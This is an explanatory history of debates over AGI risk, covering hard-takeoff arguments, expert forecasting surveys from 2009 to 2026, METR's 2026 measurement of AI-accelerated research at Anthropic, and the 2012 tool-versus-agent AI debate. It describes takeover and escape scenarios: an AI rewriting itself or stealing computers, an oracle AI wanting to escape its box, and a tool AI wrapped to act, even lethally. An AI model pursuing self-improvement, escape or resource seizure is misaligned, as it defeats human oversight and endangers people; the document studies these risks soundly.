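Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not think he could estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He thought an intelligence explosion was likely, and had written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", but he disagreed with the institute about whether people would have time to study early AGIs before it happened.

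Yudkowsky tried to state the question precisely, beginning with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows the equivalent number for AI.

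That number is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it puts back into itself. He described three cases and warned that uranium is not intelligent and that the comparison proves nothing by itself.

If *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". In many computer science problems, each equal improvement takes exponentially more computing, so an amount of work *w* yields a gain of only log(*w*). An AI that reinvests this gain gets log(*w* + log(*w*)) in the next round. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, successive rounds give 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

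If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and each AI would be one small contributor to it. Growth would speed up gradually as AIs became cheaper, and people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

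If *k* for fast improvements is far above 1, an explosion follows. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky leaned towards this case. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improving a brain does not get exponentially harder. People have also never been able to use what they learned to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. He admitted that his summary of the evolutionary evidence was "incredibly oversimplified". That evidence also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and a human or machine engineer may face quite different limits.

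Yudkowsky wrote that an intelligence explosion would make the result depend much more on what people had done beforehand. He did not treat an explosion as fatal in itself, and wrote that a Friendly AI should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice".

### Proving safety or learning it by experiment

Goertzel doubted that an AI could be proven Friendly. He argued that a proof applies to the real world only through assumptions, and physicists keep revising theirs. He also thought "Friendliness" was too vague to turn into the precise goal a proof would need, and he suspected that any intelligence running on a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals while modifying itself, and he thought it came closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had published. GOLEM would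 need far too much computing power to build.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video-game characters, and study both their ethics and their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from these experiments. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny", a machine moderately smarter than people that would guard against dangerous technology. Legg was starting DeepMind at about this time, based on a related idea. Goertzel worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about a takeoff. He also saw harm in waiting, since AGI could help cure diseases, and suggested that those who held it back were "killing my grandma".

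This plan depends heavily on gradual progress. If an artificial toddler can take off while its builders are still running experiments, they will not get to the theory. Goertzel knew this but did not believe it would happen. His disagreement with the institute about proof therefore came largely from their disagreement about takeoff speed.

Muehlhauser conceded to Wang that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible" and looked impossible at the time. He still thought it worth attempting, because it might be the only way to a good future and much of the work, such as finding out what people actually want, did not require an AGI. When Wang said that more safety comes only from more research on everything, Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should therefore make bird flu deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison, but said that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that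 people who don't know how to build an AGI are unlikely to know how to make one safe.

The institute stuck to theory. Open Philanthropy (2013) published notes of a conversation that describe Paul Christiano developing a "probabilistic metamathematics" that came out of one of the institute's workshops, roughly a way for a system to reason about the truth of its own statements. Holden Karnofsky, who asked the questions, had already criticised the institute for overlooking AI that works as a tool.

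Goertzel ended the dialogues with a point about the burden of proof. He admitted that his faith in OpenCog was an intuition his arguments could not fully support, and said the same of the institute's fears. But he argued that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's project takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria.

### Multiplying the probabilities

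The physicist Michael Nielsen tried at about the same time to work out how confident anyone could reasonably be. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* he split the story into three events:

- A: people build human-level AI within 100 years.
- B: those machines rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

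C requires B, and B requires A, so P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B). For each factor, Nielsen asked what range of values a person could defend without claiming to understand minds better than anyone does, rather than picking a single value.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
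| Product | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

Even a determined sceptic therefore ends up at about 1 in 500, and a moderate person somewhere between 1% and 50%.

One commenter objected that the answer depends on how many steps the story is divided into. If every step gets a range of about 0.2 to 0.9, splitting the last step in two changes its range to between 0.04 and 0.81, although nothing in the world has changed. Nielsen could correctly reply that the estimates for the two halves would have to multiply back to the original estimate, but then the ranges are judgements that the formula does little to constrain.

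Nielsen's event C is a transformation, not an extinction, so the Scary Idea needs a further step. It also assumes A, since it concerns what follows if somebody succeeds. On Goertzel's reconstruction, its probability is therefore the chance of a hard takeoff multiplied by the chance that the takeoff is fatal. For the product to reach 95%, each chance would have to be about 97.5% if they were equal. Nielsen said he would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who put even human-level AI at 99%, and the same caution applies here. If the chance of a hard takeoff were 80%, the top of his moderate range, the chance of extinction by this route would be at most 80%, even if every takeoff killed everyone. People could also die without a hard takeoff, which adds something to the total.

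The arithmetic supports Goertzel's objection to "almost sure", but it helps him much less against the milder position Salamon fell back on at Rutgers, that even a small chance of human extinction calls for great care. Goertzel called this a platitude. His substantive reply was that AGI would also protect people from other dangers, but neither side estimated the size of that benefit.

### The evidence on takeoff speed in 2026

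The chance of a takeoff is the one part of the dispute that has now been measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed its staff. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number.

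Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remained in control but that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR had made a similar criticism of Anthropic in May, when it found that a staff survey did little to support the company's account of the risk from automated research (METR, 2026).

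The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

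Even with these doubts, the fizzle looks less likely than it did in 2013. AI is already helping to make better AI, and METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. But a doubled speed is consistent with either combustion or explosion. A company might get one large boost from a new kind of tool and then continue at the higher speed, whereas in an explosion each boost brings the next one sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI is heading towards an explosion. He extrapolates, "naively" by his own account, to AI that fully improves itself in less than a year. He also notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

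Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treat the shape of the growth curve as an open question. Self-improvement is one of their four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling up AGI, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AIs working together. They write that self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling takes a year, the next might take six months and the one after that three, so that infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. No physical process grows this way for long, because obstacles usually flatten the curve into an S. The automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows at what point obstacles will start to slow growth.

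They also describe a source of growth that Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario leaves out. Each year, better chips multiply the available computing power by about 1.5, more investment by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by 3. Together that is a factor of 11.25, or conservatively about tenfold. If capability grows only with the logarithm of effort, a tenfold increase in effort each year still raises capability by the same amount each year. While investors were paying for this growth, the machines would not have to fund their own improvement.

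So far, events look more like Goertzel's gradual path than like a lone program rewriting itself over a week. But they do not quite fit his expectations, because AI began to speed up AI research before any machine existed that Legg, for one, would call an AGI. Goertzel's plan also assumed that people would proceed "carefully and openly" and choose the next step together. In September, in the same weeks as METR's measurements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

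None of this bears on whether a takeoff would be fatal, and Goertzel and Yudkowsky have hardly changed their views on that question. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which restates the Scary Idea but treats a safety proof as far out of reach. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by training and do not understand what goals result, and they want governments to halt the race to superintelligence by international agreement. Goertzel replied the same year with *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He objected that Yudkowsky still treats intelligence as abstract optimisation, although a real mind's values depend on how people build it and bring it up. He had made much the same argument to Salamon's audience at Rutgers fifteen years earlier.

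## Surveys and interviews of researchers, 2009–2013

Goertzel argued against the Scary Idea partly by naming well-informed people who did not accept it, but a few examples are weak evidence. Between 2009 and 2013, several people, including Goertzel, asked researchers more systematically when they expected AGI and whether they feared it.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports two older polls for comparison. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or close to the field. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth fifty years after the field's founding workshop, polled their audience. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 thought machines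 would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would.

### At the AGI conferences

In March 2009 Goertzel, his father Ted and Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, gave a paper questionnaire to 21 participants in the AGI-09 conference. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent AI laboratories, and one was a patent attorney. The participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human ability.

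According to *AGI-09 Survey* by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, the median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the schoolchild milestone and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. Participants disagreed about the order of the milestones. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine capable of it would have to hide its superior abilities to pass for a person.

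Respondents also had to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year (some copies misprinted this as $1 billion). This changed their predicted dates by only a few years. Several thought so much money would slow the work by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues point out that these people would have gained most from the money, so they were probably sincere. Goertzel soon afterward sought $5 million a year in funding.

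Participants estimated the chance of a "negative-to-humanity outcome" if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. Four of them, about a fifth of the respondents at a conference devoted to building AGI, put it above 60% whoever the builder was. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The others thought the builder mattered but disagreed about which would be worst. Some were more afraid of AGI itself, and others of the people who would control it, as Gubrud had been. A negative outcome can mean something much milder than extinction, so these answers do not show how many accepted the Scary Idea.

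Two years later Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed two questions to people who had registered for AGI-11, and 60 out of more than 200 replied. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% agreed that it would be a net positive for humankind. They could only answer true or false, so a person who saw a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of a wonderful outcome might well have answered "true".

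Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled a more mixed audience of philosophers, computer scientists and others at an Oxford conference in January 2011, collecting 35 forms, about 41% of the possible total. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks were 2028, 2050 and 2150. One respondent's 90% date was the year 10,000. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported that many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad results, so the audience had not simply split into optimists and pessimists.

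Respondents estimated when AI would reach human-level intelligence, and also the probability that Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* four weeks later. The median estimate for Watson was 64.5%, and Watson won.

### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, a Less Wrong member with no academic post, emailed questions to AI researchers and other academics and published their answers on the site under the username XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* dates the interviews to 2011–2013. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 of the 37 people he interviewed gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 respectively.

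The interviewer first asked researchers when they expected "human-level machine intelligence". He later asked when they expected AI that was roughly as good as people, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A machine could meet the later definition without being able to do manual work, which may be one reason why the estimated dates are early.

His question about danger asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". He defined this as an AGI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". This is close to the Scary Idea, since it treats any AGI without a safety proof as badly done. AI Impacts, which printed an arbitrary selection of the answers, concluded that most respondents found extinction implausible. They got there by quite different routes:

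- Pat Hayes, one of the field's senior figures, answered: "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."
- Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, saw danger only in AI so stupid that it killed people by accident, and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog.
- J. Storrs Hall, one of the authors of the roadmap, thought extinction unlikely but conceivable. He imagined a military building AI into a doomsday device and another military calling its bluff.
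- Michael Dyer considered the loss of human dominance certain. He thought people would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

Nilsson's answers are the most surprising, because he accepted nearly everything the Singularity Institute said about takeoff but put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01%. He replaced Kruel's definition with his own employment test, and gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as the dates by which machines would do about 80% of jobs as well as people, the last with 90% probability. He gave such a machine a 50% chance of improving itself to vastly superhuman intelligence within days, and a 90% chance of doing so within five years. These figures imply a 45% chance (90% × 50%) of a takeoff by 2100 that lasts only days, so at most about one such takeoff in 4,500 could be fatal. He did not explain why he thought the risk was so low. He considered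 nuclear terrorism and climate change greater risks, although he wanted work on friendly AI to begin at once and grow as AGI approached.

Legg gave early dates for human-level AI and feared its consequences. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

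### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, ran the largest survey of the period. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people and received 170 answers. They avoided words such as "AGI" and "singularity", which they associated with particular camps, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

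They approached four groups: attendees of Müller's 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most cited AI authors.

| Group | Answers | 50% date | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad outcome | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
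| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The dates and the superintelligence figures are medians, and the last two columns are means. The figures in the last column are included in the column before it. For all respondents together, the 10% date was 2022 and the 90% date was 2075. They gave superintelligence only a 10% chance of arriving within two years of high-level machine intelligence, so few of them expected as fast a takeoff as Nilsson did.

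The AGI group expected AGI earliest and gave the highest probability to catastrophe. But they also gave a 53% probability to good or extremely good outcomes, which helps explain how most AGI-11 respondents could call AGI a net positive. The most cited authors expected AGI only ten years later than the AGI group but thought catastrophe was a third as likely.

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to select the research approaches they thought would contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience with 42% each. Neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%), which today's strongest systems rely on, ranked slightly lower. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors.

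### Who answered, and what they were answering

About two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The survey's headline estimate, a roughly one-in-three chance of a bad outcome, therefore mostly reflects the views of those audiences. Among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors, the estimate was about one in five. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups twice, once in each.

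Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it "a biased questionnaire". He thought that even asking about superintelligence showed a misunderstanding of AI's failures. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate researchers' confidence in AGI. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered. The two from the most cited group expected AGI earlier than their colleagues, but three answers are too few to show whether refusals skewed the results.

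Twenty-eight respondents ticked "never" for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. Counting them as infinitely late would push the median 90% date beyond 2075. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should have explained "most professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave dates. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year and calculated how far ahead it was. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them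 from dying.

One explanation for the cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead is that they make a researcher's work look relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career. The surveys fit this explanation only loosely, because the 50% date was about 24 years away for Kruel's experts, 27 for Müller and Bostrom's, 31 for AGI-09 and 39 for the Oxford audience.

Experts forecast well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. AGI forecasters had no such feedback, because no AGI had ever been built. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also distinguishes grind from insight. Grind is work that more people and money will reliably finish, so a manager can estimate when it will be done. Insight requires a new idea, so its timing is harder to predict. The paper's example is predicting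 when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

People who think AGI needs only faster computers can extrapolate to predict when it will arrive, but this doesn't work for those who think it needs several new ideas. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disagreements are mostly about history and how technology changes, so technical knowledge of AI does not settle them. That would explain why the experts in the database did no better than anyone else.

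### Legg's forecast, worked through

Legg told Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In December 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged. He gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or peak, of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. The event can never come before the starting date, and the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The median wait *m* and the spread σ determine the curve. The peak is at *m* × e^(−σ²), and the 10% and 90% points are at *m* × e^(−1.28σ) and *m* × e^(1.28σ).

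If time is counted from 2011 and 2028 is the median, then *m* is 17 years and the peak is at 14 years, so σ² = ln(17/14) ≈ 0.194 and σ ≈ 0.44. The 10% point is 17 × e^(−0.56) ≈ 9.7 years, or about 2021, and the 90% point is 17 × e^(0.56) ≈ 29.9 years, or about 2041. If 2028 is the mean, as Legg wrote, the range is narrower, from about 2021 to 2036.

Legg's answer to Kruel covered 2018 to 2050. A log-normal curve also fits that range quite well, but σ has to be about 0.67, and the peak moves to about 2022. Legg had written a thesis on machine superintelligence, yet the two versions of his forecast differ by nine years or more at the late end. Most survey respondents had probably thought about the numbers less carefully, so their 10% and 90% dates are very rough.

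The narrower curve gave about a 39% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, so Legg's view that AGI has not arrived is only weak evidence against it. But once those years have passed without AGI, the forecaster has to redistribute that 39% over the remaining years, which moves the median from 2028 to about 2032. In September 2026 Legg's forecast was still 2028. Either progress since 2011 has been faster than he expected, or the target has become easier, since he now forecasts "minimal AGI".

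He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple problems it had not seen before. The closest match is probably DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. It appeared in May 2022, a little over two years later than he predicted.

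### The newest forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences, reaching many more applied researchers than the early surveys did. The year by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, analysed 1,580 answers collected in December 2024, and published the results in September 2026.

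Over eight years, researchers' estimates of the time left until AGI fell from 45 years to 18. The estimates would have stayed the same if researchers always placed AGI a fixed distance away, so something has changed their views. The estimates are now also within the 15-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala warned about.

The wording of the questions still has a large effect on the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the equivalent date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. In the latest survey the two dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Machines that did everything better and more cheaply would presumably be able to do every job, so much of that gap must come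 from how people react to the questions.

Applied researchers have become more worried. In the latest survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, which matches the mean for existential catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and is more than twice the 8% that their most cited authors gave. The questions differ, but views once typical of AGI conferences are now common at mainstream ones.

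In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said it would never come. More than half thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. In June, LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters with good track records, used a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Lee also criticises the investor Nathan Benaich, whose *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so the prediction can't be scored.

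Hassabis's forecasts have shortened faster than those in the surveys. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AGI seriously, which is a reason to be careful with his dates but doesn't show that they are wrong.

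Recent short-term forecasts partly show who has judged AI progress well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions over 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The LEAP panel made one especially large error, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

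AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, and that their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. Their accuracy doesn't vindicate the early date, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected AGI after 2030 had done just as well. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the scores are a poor measure of the ability to do real work.

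### The early forecasts in late 2026

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to measure accuracy. The dates by which the AGI-09 respondents, Müller and Bostrom's respondents and Kruel's experts gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving have all passed. If AGI has not arrived, that is the outcome each group considered 90% likely. Their 50% dates are still nine to 24 years away.

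The intermediate milestones are more informative. Participants in the AGI-09 survey gave a median date of 2030 for machines passing third-grade exams, which machines already do easily. They expected Nobel-quality science around 2045. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely work of that quality, though mathematics has no Nobel prize, and the proof came 19 years early. One participant's suggestion that brilliant science might be easier than imitating a person now looks perceptive.

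Some people named a milestone after which they expected human-level AI within five years. Hector Levesque, who worked on how machines represent knowledge, told Kruel his was reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old, which language models have had for some time. One of the Oxford respondents chose AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. By that person's estimate, the results of autumn 2026 would put human-level AI by about 2031.

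Kruel's later definition may be the first that machines meet, because it allowed uneven abilities and did not require a body. Machines already meet it in mathematics and are close in programming. The case is weaker in science and engineering, since METR found that people at Anthropic still directed the research. The first large batch of forecasts to come due will be from the AGI-11 survey, where nearly half of the respondents said "before 2030". Barrat and Goertzel asked them about AGI "however I define it", so each respondent will have to decide whether the prediction came true.

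## Tool AI and agent AI: the 2012 debate

Some donors who worried about AGI kept asking Holden Karnofsky whether to give money to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky had worked at a hedge fund before he started the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think the institute was a strong choice for a donor. GiveWell had kept to areas such as international aid, and when it widened its scope in 2011, he looked into the institute more seriously.

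### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's main donors. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn kept arguing by email for six weeks and agreed to publish the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared his attitude to that of a patient seeking a cure for a terminal disease. Karnofsky thought working on AGI safety in 2011 was like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to prepare for it. He said that if there was a bomb, the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

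Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed less about when AGI might arrive. Tallinn gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades, which Karnofsky called not unreasonable. But Karnofsky expected teams of people and narrow AI to make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. If an AGI did come first, he expected it to work like Google Maps. He sketched such a program in a few lines of code. It works out what the user wants, predicts the result of each possible action, scores the results and reports the best action, but never carries it out.

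Tallinn replied that anyone could connect a trivial "master program" that kept asking the machine for the best action and did whatever it recommended. His example was a program that asked what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a master program would probably work, but thought the machine's owner would have little reason to write one. He argued that a greedy owner would ask for superweapons and keep control of them, and a cautious owner would not let the machine loose.

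Tallinn eventually summarized Karnofsky's position as three claims: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build a different kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but close enough. Tallinn thought Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that all three were true, which would require about 99.7% confidence in each if they were independent and equally likely. Tallinn himself put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%.

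### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), posted on Less Wrong, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or still lacked a clear published answer.

Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the most intelligent and best-qualified people in the world had checked a formal argument for the safety of the institute's design, he thought switching the machine on would still carry a more than 90% chance of an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would bring. The formal definition of safety might fail to capture what the designers meant, or capture it perfectly and still have terrible consequences that nobody foresaw. The machine might also have good goals but a mistaken model of the world.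 He quoted a Less Wrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish mistaken security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. Yudkowsky asked how he could know in advance that 100 experts would all miss something, since what people want is complicated but not infinitely so. Yudkowsky also said he had never thought a proof made an AI safe. In his view, an AI with a proof that its goals would survive self-modification might work, and an AI without one was certain to fail. They agreed that a proof was not enough but disagreed about whether there was a better way to proceed.

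Karnofsky also doubted the institute as an organisation because it had few impressive endorsements, set itself no tests that it could fail, and claimed special insight into rational thinking with few achievements to support the claim. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this reasoning and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk should set their money aside until a better organisation appeared.

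### Google Maps as a model for AGI

His second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. He defined both as two-step programs:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data | Show the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives |
| Agent | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data | Carry out the action |

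Suppose a driver asks Google Maps for a route to the airport. The program estimates 30 minutes by motorway, 34 through the town and 41 along the coast, and recommends the motorway. The driver likes the sea and takes the coast road. The program displays the times but isn't designed to make the driver follow the fastest route, so nothing in its design would lead it to hide the coast road or exaggerate the traffic there. A self-driving car could make the same calculation and then act on it by taking the motorway.

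Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which the institute had discussed. He took an oracle to be an agent that might want to escape because people lock it in a box and force it to answer questions, whereas a tool would want nothing. He thought people could use a tool-AGI to work on the problem of Friendliness, and to test a set of goals on paper before giving them to any machine that could act.

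Holden Karnofsky thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all existing software, including Google Search and Siri, could run as a tool. Watson, for example, could display its best answers with a score for each instead of speaking one aloud. He was extrapolating from the applied software of 2012 to AGI, and he reasoned about friendliness the same way. Watson's programmers judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so he thought the methods that made an AGI intelligent might also make it do what people wanted.

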